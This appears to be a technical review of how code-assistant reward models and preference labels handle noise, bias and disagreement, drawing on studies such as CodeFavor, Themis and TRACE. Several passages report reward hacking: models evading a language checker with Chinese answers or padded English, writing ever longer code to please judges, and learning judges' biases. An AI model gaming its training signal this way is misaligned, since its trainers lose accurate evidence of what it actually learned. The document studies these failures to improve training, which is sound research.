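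A single error rate also can't fit data whose noise varies from pair to pair. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes this as the typical case, since complex or ambiguous requests cause more disagreement. If a project assumes a 14% error rate for all its code labels, it will overcorrect the labels for correctness and undercorrect the labels for efficiency. An easy improvement would be to set a separate rate for each quality, based on a small audit. But where most developers miss a flaw, more than half the labels are wrong, and assuming any rate below 50% can't correct them.

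### Wrong rewards in code training

The closest experiments on code corrupt test results instead of developers' votes. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 374 short Python problems and reversed some of the test results. The model made several attempts at each problem, and training favoured the better ones. With clean results, its average reward on held-out problems, which is roughly the share of tests passed, was 0.890. When the results were reversed for up to 20% of the groups of attempts, the average stayed within one point of this score. At 30% it was two points lower, and at 40% and above it was clearly lower. The margins of error are wide, and at 20% the true effect could be anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

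The pattern of errors mattered as well as their number. Reversing every result in 10% of the groups of attempts lowered the best score from 0.900 with clean results to 0.891, while reversing 10% of individual test results lowered it to 0.854. Reversing a whole group reverses its training update, but nine groups in ten are still right, so the average update keeps its direction and shrinks to 80% of its size. Individual errors can instead make a bad attempt look better than a good one in the same group. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs.

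Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, offer a theory of how much error such training can survive. They take the share of correct programs that get a reward and subtract the share of wrong programs that get one:

$$J = P(\text{reward} \mid \text{correct}) - P(\text{reward} \mid \text{wrong})$$

The model improves when $J$ is positive, with noise only slowing it down, and gets worse when $J$ is negative. Their experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks match this boundary at $J=0$. For symmetric flips, $J$ equals $1-2\varepsilon$, the same factor as in robust DPO.

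But $J$ can change as the model learns. In Wen and colleagues' study, training raised the share of faulty programs that students approved from 29.6% to 47.9%. Assuming the students approved 80% of correct programs throughout, $J$ would have fallen from 0.50 to 0.32.

The noise tolerance that Plesner and colleagues found probably doesn't carry over to stored preference labels. They drew new errors each time a problem came up in training, so the errors partly averaged out, whereas a wrong label in a dataset is wrong every time the model trains on it. *ROPO* cites a finding that 10% more noise can cut DPO's win rate by 30%.

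Systematic errors are even more dangerous because a model can learn to trigger or avoid them, as *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out. In an extreme example from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a checker rejected every answer written in English. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and an OLMo model filled its answers with repeated English words that the language detector failed to identify as English. Both models then kept improving at the task. If annotators consistently reject uncommented code, an assistant can just as easily learn to comment every line.

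### Checking labels with tests

Tests can correct a developer's label, but they are sometimes wrong too. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of real repair tasks in which hidden tests decide the reward. Two language models looked for tests that might reject a correct fix, then wrote such a fix and ran the tests on it. Of the 2,001 tasks they judged, 55% had at least one test that rejected a reasonable fix.

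In one task, the model had to mark an old way of passing data as deprecated, but the instructions didn't specify the wording of the warning. The hidden test required the original developers' exact sentence. All eight attempts in one group added a warning, but only the two that reproduced that sentence passed. Training therefore rewarded the model for recalling text it had probably seen before.

Many training projects drop tasks that the model never solves, assuming they are too hard or broken, but this filter keeps the faulty tasks that the model sometimes solves, which cause most of the harm. In Zhang and colleagues' sample of original tasks, 74% of the never-solved tasks had a faulty test, compared with 20% of those the model sometimes solved. However, training on a never-solved task hardly changes the model, because there are no successful attempts to compare with the failed ones.

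The team trained a 9-billion-parameter model on sets of 512 tasks. The original tasks raised its average score on two benchmarks by 1.4 points, the filtered tasks by 0.9 and the audited tasks by 3.9. The exact gains are uncertain with three runs per set, but the results are good evidence that checking labels brings a benefit that dropping hard cases can't.

Tests also passed wrong code. On the audited tasks, at least 26% of the distinct patches that passed broke something else. Adding tests that caught a quarter of these patches didn't measurably change the trained model's benchmark scores, perhaps because the benchmarks' tests miss the same kind of fault.

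*Teaching Your Models to Understand Code via Focal Preference Alignment* (2025) points out that a pair built from pass rates shows which program is better, but not which part of the worse one is at fault. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) tests each function separately by inserting it into a reference program. When the same functions were run inside the model's own program instead, 89.4% of the labels stayed the same, so roughly one in ten depended on the surrounding code.

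### Supervised training or DPO

If a program can supply reliable labels, a trainer still has to decide how to use them. In *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, Yin and colleagues compared supervised training on the chosen answers, DPO, and supervised training followed by DPO. They also tried a combined method, Adaptive Preference Optimization (APO), whose loss is

$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{supervised}}$$

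where $\alpha$ is the average probability (a geometric mean) that the model gives each token of the answer. Supervised training dominates while the model still finds the chosen answer unlikely, and DPO takes over later.

The pairs come from programming-contest problems, and the labels come from tests, deliberately inserted vulnerabilities and automatic measurements. No developer judged the pairs, despite the paper's title. For example, to compare efficiency, the team paired the correct solution that needed the fewest processor instructions with the one that needed the most. For conciseness, it paired the shortest with the longest.

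The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, one of six models the team trained. Except for security, each figure is the share of 500 problems for which at least one of five programs passed every test and met the standard. The security figure is the share of programs that were secure on a separate benchmark. *Code smells* are patterns that suggest poor design.

| Quality | Before | Supervised | DPO | Supervised, then DPO | APO |
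|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 20.8% | 27.0% | 25.4% | 25.8% | 24.8% |
| Security | 70.2% | 86.8% | 71.9% | 86.4% | 86.5% |
| No code smells | 18.0% | 23.6% | 23.0% | 22.6% | 20.0% |
| Efficiency | 18.4% | 18.4% | 17.8% | 18.8% | 19.2% |
| Low complexity | 6.6% | 22.8% | 18.6% | 20.4% | 21.8% |
| Conciseness | 11.4% | 17.0% | 16.2% | 18.2% | 19.0% |

Yin and colleagues conclude that supervised training is enough for the first three qualities, where a program can confirm that an answer is good enough. They recommend adding DPO for the other three, where a better answer may always exist. The evidence for the first claim is solid, since adding DPO lowered correctness for five of the six models and left the sixth unchanged.

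The evidence for the second claim is weaker. On efficiency, adding DPO raised four models' scores by at most 0.4 points, or two problems out of 500, and lowered another's by 2.6 points. On complexity, it lowered the scores of five models. APO did better on efficiency, beating supervised training for five models, but it never did so on correctness.

These labels also have very little random noise, because counting instructions gives nearly the same result every time. The comparison might come out differently with human labels. If a developer picks the slower of two correct programs, supervised training still teaches the model a program that works, while DPO also makes the model less likely to write the faster one. The study did not test this.

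### What to do with a disputed pair

The easiest way to clean human labels is to drop the pairs on which annotators disagree, but this can remove the labels a project needs most. Suppose a project has three developers judge 1,000 pairs and keeps only the unanimous labels. In 100 of the pairs, one version contains a vulnerability. Each developer notices the vulnerability one time in three, and otherwise picks the insecure version because it is shorter. On the other 900 pairs, each developer is right 95% of the time.

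About 772 of the 900 ordinary pairs remain, nearly all with the right label. Of the 100 vulnerable pairs, 33 remain, and about 30 of those have the wrong label, because all three developers miss a flaw much more often than all three notice it. The finished dataset is 96% accurate overall but 11% accurate on vulnerabilities, compared with 33% for a single developer.

The 195 disputed pairs, meanwhile, include 67 of the 100 vulnerabilities, which a specialist or a security test could have settled.

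Where no test can settle a dispute, a project can keep it as a weak preference. One way is to replace the label with a probability $p$:

$$-p\,\log\sigma(s) - (1-p)\,\log\sigma(-s)$$

Here $s$ is the reward model's score gap. This is the conservative loss with a separate noise rate, $1-p$, for each pair. A two-to-one vote could give a $p$ of 0.67. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that sets $p$ to 0.95 for the strongest preferences and 0.65 for the weakest.

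They object that such numbers are arbitrary. Their method learns from the data how large a score gap separates "slightly better" from "better". It often, but not always, did best on general chat benchmarks, and the leading methods were sometimes nearly tied.

They also corrupted the ratings in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 data. Moving every rating one step up or down barely changed the benchmark score, which was 84.6% compared with 84.3% for the original ratings. The scale includes zero, so a one-step change never reverses a preference. Replacing half the ratings with random ones, which reverses about a fifth of the preferences, lowered the score to 75.7%. A preference's direction therefore seems to matter much more than its exact strength. On code, these models scored close to chance even with clean labels, so the experiment can't show how noise affects code preferences.

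Another option is to let a model relabel the data. If the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.1 and the noise rate is 20%, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the label is right:

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9} \approx 0.31$$

The program can then reverse the label or give it less weight. *PLC-DPO* (2026) similarly corrects labels, and tests the correction on chat data with up to 30% of pairs swapped. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) instead gives suspicious pairs less weight. It reports better results than other noise-resistant methods on chat data, whether labels were flipped at random or always in favour of shorter answers.

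These methods work well if surprising labels are usually mistakes. But if one specialist chooses the secure `find_user` and the model favours the insecure version, as the other annotators do, the program will treat the specialist's label as a mistake and replace it with the wrong one. Relabelling is much safer for code when a test confirms the change.

### Different tastes

Even when every label is right, training can exaggerate a difference in taste. If 60% of engineers prefer sparse comments, the reward model learns to score them higher by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. Reinforcement learning then multiplies the odds of sparse comments by $e^{0.41/\beta}$. When $\beta$ is 0.1, the factor is about 58, so an assistant that began with an even split ends up writing sparse comments 98% of the time. Dropping disputed pairs makes this worse. If a project keeps only the pairs on which three engineers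 agree, the share favouring sparse comments rises from 60% to 77% before training starts.

One remedy is to give the reward model each judge's group $g$, such as a company or a team, so that it learns a separate score $r(x, y, g)$ for each group. This requires enough labels from every group, and the model can learn a group's shared error as a preference. If one team always builds database commands by joining strings, a model of that team's preferences will reward insecure code. Group scores therefore make sense for comments and naming, but not for anything that can be tested.

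*Themis* (2026) separates preferences by criterion instead of by person. It trains code reward models on more than 350,000 preferences, each tied to one of five criteria, and takes many of its pairs from code changes that had a single purpose. A team could then decide how much weight to give speed relative to readability. But two teams that disagree about whether comments make code more readable would still get the same readability score for the same code.

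A team that can put its preferences into words may find it simplest to add a rule to the request, such as "comment only non-obvious lines". The assistant can then follow a different rule for another team.

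## Using models to predict or replace developers' choices

Having three developers label one pair of programs in CodePrefBench cost about $6.10. Liu and colleagues estimate that Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from 2024, could label the pair for about six cents, and that a small model trained for the job could do it for less than a hundredth of a cent. A model also applies the same instructions to every pair, and it can judge code that nobody can run.

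The saving from using models instead of developers is worthwhile only if the models' labels are good. Models are much better at identifying which program is faster or safer than at predicting which one a particular developer will choose.

### CodeFavor: a judge trained without votes

In 2024, Liu and colleagues trained small models to choose between two pieces of code without using any developers' votes. Their method, CodeFavor, makes preference pairs in two ways:

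- *From commits*, the recorded changes to a project. Llama 3 70B read 22,469 changes to Python code, explained each one and discarded those without a clear purpose. It rewrote the rest as a request with two answers, with the newer version as the chosen one. This produced 20,641 pairs.
- *From corrections*. The much weaker Llama 3 8B answered 50,661 coding requests, and the 70B model reviewed the answers. If it found a serious fault, it named the fault and wrote a better version, which became the chosen answer. This produced 41,595 pairs.

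Each pair of answers comes with a criterion, such as speed or security. The model takes the request, both answers and the criterion as input and predicts which answer is better. The training data includes every pair in both orders, so the model can't learn to favour a position. Liu and colleagues trained one model on each of the two datasets and averaged the models' parameters.

The table compares the results with the developers' scores. The last two rows show the same 12-billion-parameter model before and after CodeFavor training.

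| Judge | Correctness | Efficiency | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three developers | 84.9% | 74.9% | 59.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 68.9% | 78.3% | 99.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.8% | 79.9% | 98.1% |
| Mistral Nemo | 51.4% | 69.7% | 82.9% |
| Mistral Nemo with CodeFavor | 58.8% | 77.8% | 96.6% |

The developers led by 16 points on correctness, probably because they could try the programs out. The best models led by about 40 points on security, where they picked the safer version almost every time while the developers called most pairs equal. The security pairs were easy for models, since even Mistral Nemo scored 82.9% before its CodeFavor training.

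Comments in the code made these judges less accurate. Liu and colleagues trained two models on code without comments and then tested them on code with comments. Accuracy on correctness fell from 63.0% to 59.1% for one model and from 59.5% to 53.3% for the other. Training on commented code didn't solve the problem, and average accuracy across the three qualities fell by about five points. The judges may have taken comments as evidence. For example, the comment "refuses any path outside /safedir" above `open_safe` would make the faulty check look sound. A project can strip comments before asking about correctness and keep them when asking which version has the better comments.

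The choice of reviewer also mattered. When the 8B model reviewed its own answers, it judged 27.2% of them good enough, compared with 17.9% when the 70B model reviewed them. The judge trained on the pairs from self-review averaged 68.2% instead of 75.3%. Liu and colleagues suspect that models favour their own work, but a weaker reviewer would also miss more faults in anyone's code, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

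### Current reward models for code

All of these models are now old. *Themis* tested about 50 newer reward models on roughly 8,900 pairs in eight programming languages and found that most had learned to recognise correct code and little else. The table shows a selection, including the reward model from *CodeScaler* and two that the Themis team trained.

| Reward model | Correctness | Speed | Memory use | Readability | Security |
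|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceCodeRM 32B | 73.7% | 57.9% | 40.5% | 46.4% | 49.6% |
| CodeScaler 8B | 87.4% | 61.3% | 72.3% | 73.5% | 73.3% |
| Athene-RM 70B | 87.7% | 67.1% | 77.2% | 75.5% | 78.3% |
| Themis-RM 8B | 91.8% | 83.7% | 92.0% | 86.1% | 93.3% |
| Themis-RM 32B | 94.3% | 85.0% | 95.2% | 87.6% | 94.6% |

The Themis models have an advantage because the same procedure turned commits into pairs for both their training data and part of the test. However, the team used different projects and later dates for the test. Even accounting for the advantage, an 8-billion-parameter model beating a 70-billion-parameter one by 15 points on security is good evidence that training data matters more than size.

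Telling the model which quality to judge also helps. The 8B model averaged 89.8% when the prompt named the relevant quality and 88.2% when it listed all five. Models that write out a score as text did badly, and some fell below 50%. *Themis* attributes this to their coarse scales, which presumably give both answers the same score too often.

In most of the pairs behind the model's 87.6% for readability, the chosen answer is a change that somebody proposed as an improvement and a project accepted, and several language models then agreed on its purpose. Such pairs leave out the cases where good engineers would disagree, so the score doesn't mean that the model predicts developers' taste.

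### Thirteen judges and real votes

Developers' own votes are a harder test. Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, collected about 500 votes for each of three kinds of work: completions from Copilot Arena, edits from EDIT-Bench, and coding conversations from the website Chatbot Arena. For completions, they kept only votes for the second suggestion, a sensible precaution because developers tend to choose the top one.

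Their framework, TRACE, compared these votes with the verdicts of 13 judges: seven general models, four models trained specifically to judge, and two small reward models. Each judge saw every pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time. In the table, the first figure is how often a judge matched the developer on pairs where the swap didn't change its verdict. The figure in brackets is the share of such pairs. This share is calculated from the two accuracy figures that Mittal and colleagues report, assuming their overall accuracy counts a changed verdict as wrong.

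| Judge | Completions | Edits | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.1% (82%) | 54.0% (72%) | 64.5% (81%) |
| GPT-5 | 62.7% (86%) | 53.4% (76%) | 62.3% (83%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 62.2% (83%) | 53.8% (77%) | 65.6% (88%) |
| Skywork Critic 70B | 63.3% (77%) | 56.1% (57%) | 61.9% (83%) |
| Atla Selene 1 70B | 62.0% (74%) | 54.4% (56%) | 67.4% (36%) |
| GRM-Gemma 2B (reward model) | 60.8% (100%) | 45.8% (100%) | 53.4% (100%) |

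The best scores are 18 points above guessing for completions, 6 for edits and 17 for chat, but even these overstate how well the judges perform. Atla Selene has the top score for chat, but it gave inconsistent answers on almost two-thirds of the pairs. Replacing each judge's inconsistent answers with coin flips would lower the best scores to about 65% for completions, 54% for edits and 64% for chat.

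The two reward models score each answer separately, so swapping the order of the answers can't affect them, but they did no better overall. High scores on standard tests, such as Skywork Critic's 93.3% on RewardBench, didn't carry over to this task either.

### What the judges weigh differently

TRACE also looks for the reasons behind the disagreements. GPT-4o read sample pairs and described how the answers differed, while three engineers explained their choices on 30 pairs for each kind of work. A model merged these descriptions and explanations into ten criteria for each kind. GPT-5.1 then gave each pair a score $s_i$ on each criterion $i$. The score was 1 if the second answer was better, −1 if the first was, and 0 if they were equal or if swapping the answers changed the score.

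In its simplest form, the last step fits this formula once to the developers' choices and once to each judge's:

$$P(\text{second answer chosen}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \beta_i s_i\Big)$$

The weight $\beta_i$ measures how strongly a criterion is associated with being chosen. For completions, GPT-5's weight on "explicitness and clarity" was 0.50 lower than the developers'. Suppose two completions are identical except that the first contains `uc = len(u)` where the second contains `user_count = len(users)`. GPT-5's odds of picking the second are then about 0.61 ($e^{-0.5}$) times the developers' odds.

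Several judges also gave too much weight to whether a completion matched the expected logic. In chat, they overvalued explanations of the code and undervalued detail specific to the user's problem. For edits, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 70B undervalued clarity, while Skywork Critic overvalued it.

In one example, the code had to compute, for each day, how many days in a row a stock's price had been no higher than that day's. The first suggestion handled every day in a single loop. The second suggestion set the first day's answer with `out[0] = 1` and started the loop on the second day. Five of the eight judges that did not change their verdict picked the first suggestion, but the developer picked the second.

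The individual gaps between judges and developers are unreliable. Mittal and colleagues list 35 significant ones, but 13 judges and 30 criteria allow 390 comparisons, of which about 20 would look significant by chance. Pooling the judges gives a more reliable result, with significant gaps on 8 of the 30 criteria. Even then, a gap doesn't show whether the judges or the developers were right. A judge that puts more weight on logic may be checking something that a developer with only a few seconds did not.

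### How well could any judge do?

No judge can match developers every time, because developers disagree with one another. Mittal and colleagues measured this disagreement by comparing the original user's choice with the majority vote of other people. The two agreed on 83.3% of completions, 66.7% of edits and 70.0% of chat answers.

Each of these figures is based on only 30 examples. The 66.7% is 20 pairs out of 30, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 81%. For chat, the range is 52% to 83%, so the best judges may already do as well as other people. For completions, it is 66% to 93%, so people probably do better than the best judges.

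The agreement figures are not themselves a ceiling, since three people are an imperfect guide to what most developers want. Suppose that for every edit, 75% of developers would pick the same answer. A judge that sees only the request and the code can be right at most 75% of the time, by always naming the popular answer. A majority of three developers names it 84% of the time, and so agrees with a fourth developer in

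$$0.84 \times 0.75 + 0.16 \times 0.25 = 0.67$$

of cases. An agreement of 67% therefore fits a ceiling of about 75%. The same calculation gives roughly 87% for completions and 77% for chat, with wide margins because of the small samples.

If that is about right, the judges of 2025 had plenty of room to improve, especially on edits, but better reasoning would not take them past the ceiling. That would require more information about the developer, such as their project's rules or their recent choices.

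### One style in words, another in code

Mokhova and colleagues tested whether 13 models had stable preferences. They asked each model to state which style it preferred, for example minimal or extensive commenting. In a new session, they asked it to choose between two snippets written in those styles.

Random answers would match a model's stated preference half the time. GPT-5 mini matched its own 25% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 27% and Gemini 3 Flash 35%, so all three usually chose against their stated preference. Some open models looked far more consistent. Qwen3-8B matched its stated preference 90% of the time, but its choice changed every time the team swapped the options. It was choosing by position, and the matching style happened to be in the same position both times.

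Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept its choice after a swap only 35% of the time, which is hard to explain as good judgement. Still, a model might, like the experts, favour extensive comments in general but reject these particular ones, and the team didn't give its experts the same test.

Five of the models also rated the full set of pairs on the experts' scale from 0 to 5. Most used the ends of the scale almost exclusively. GPT-5 mini's ratings were distributed much like the experts', but on individual pairs they differed from the experts' average by 1.85 points, nearly the worst result of the five. A company that checked only the overall distribution would wrongly conclude that GPT-5 mini was a good substitute for its engineers.

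In 20 disputed pairs about computational complexity, the team found that GPT-5 mini sometimes judged the comments or the choice of library rather than the complexity, and sometimes ignored well-known facts about an algorithm's speed. These are plain errors, and a stronger model might not make them.

### Letting the judge use the program

Some disagreement arises because the voter has used the program and the judge has only read its code. Most judges in *BigCodeArena* did better when they were given the results of running the code, but a screenshot shows only a single moment. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi and colleagues had a *computer-use agent*, a model that operates a mouse and keyboard, try each web application before the judge compared them. The agent took up to 30 actions, looking at the screen after each one. The judge then received the request, along with the code and a session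 recording for each application.

Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the voters on 65.6% of the comparisons in Arena Webdev Preferences when given only the code, 67.6% with a screenshot added and 69.1% with the recording. The other judge, GPT 5.6 Luna, did no better with the screenshot or the recording. Chi and colleagues suspect that it reads code well but makes poor use of images. A reward model trained on earlier votes agreed with the voters 70.8% of the time.

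In a side experiment on games, a reward model given no code agreed with voters 64.4% of the time when given the opening frame, 67.8% with the first four frames and 69.3% with all 26. Four frames cover less than a second, so much of the benefit of extra frames may come from showing whether the game starts and moves properly.

Letting the judge use the program helped more when the question had a definite answer. Given a list of requirements for a game, such as that the player can stand on platforms, a judge that could play the game identified 71.1% of the unmet requirements, compared with 63.0% for a judge that saw only the code. A model that checked its own repairs by playing the game fixed 75.5% of the unmet requirements within five attempts, compared with 55.4% without playing.

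The main obstacle is the number of model calls, since an agent that looks at the screen after every action needs one each time. The Qwen Team's judge in *The Verification Horizon* plans all its actions in advance, which takes fewer calls, but it cannot react if a button does something unexpected. It was still a better training reward than judges that relied on code and still images. Models trained against those judges learned to write longer and longer code to raise their scores.

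### Dividing the work

These results suggest using programs, models and developers for different tasks. Programs should judge whatever they can check. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) found that rewards based on running or analysing the code led to gains more often than rewards for format or similarity. But a check can be too narrow. Rewarding a model called DiffuCoder only for valid syntax cut its HumanEval score from 65.2% to 49.4%.

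Model judges are better suited to broad screening, where single mistakes matter less. The Qwen Team's rubric-based judges ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did, but agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons. Ties may explain part of that low figure. Individual errors matter more in training, which uses the labels one by one, than in a ranking, where averaging hides them.

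A company with 10,000 pairs of completions that pass their tests could have a judge like Claude Sonnet 4 compare each pair in both orders, then send developers only the roughly 1,800 pairs where the two verdicts conflict. At $6.10 a pair, the developers' labels would cost about $11,000 instead of $61,000. But the judge's verdict would also differ from the developer's on about 2,600 of the remaining pairs. The saving is reasonable if the company is looking for clear faults. If the company wants to learn what its developers prefer, they also have to label a good share of the pairs where the judge's verdicts were consistent.

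The most serious objection to using model labels, even for screening, is that models tend to share biases. In TRACE, GPT-5, GPT-4o, o3-mini and Skywork Critic all overvalued explanations in chat, so a vote among the four would not remove the bias, and training then magnifies it. GPT-5's weight on explanations was 0.355 higher than the developers'. If a reward model copies that weight and $\beta$ in the RLHF objective is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the better-explained answer by an extra $e^{3.55}$, or about 35. If a similar model also evaluates the finished assistant, it will count the longer explanations as an improvement.

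Developers also have shared blind spots, as their security scores show, so replacing the models with people wouldn't remove the problem. A company can still check for it by setting aside developers' votes that no model has labelled or trained on, and by collecting new votes from different teams as the assistant changes. If the model judges give the assistant higher scores but developers don't vote for it more often, it is learning to match the judges' preferences rather than the developers'.
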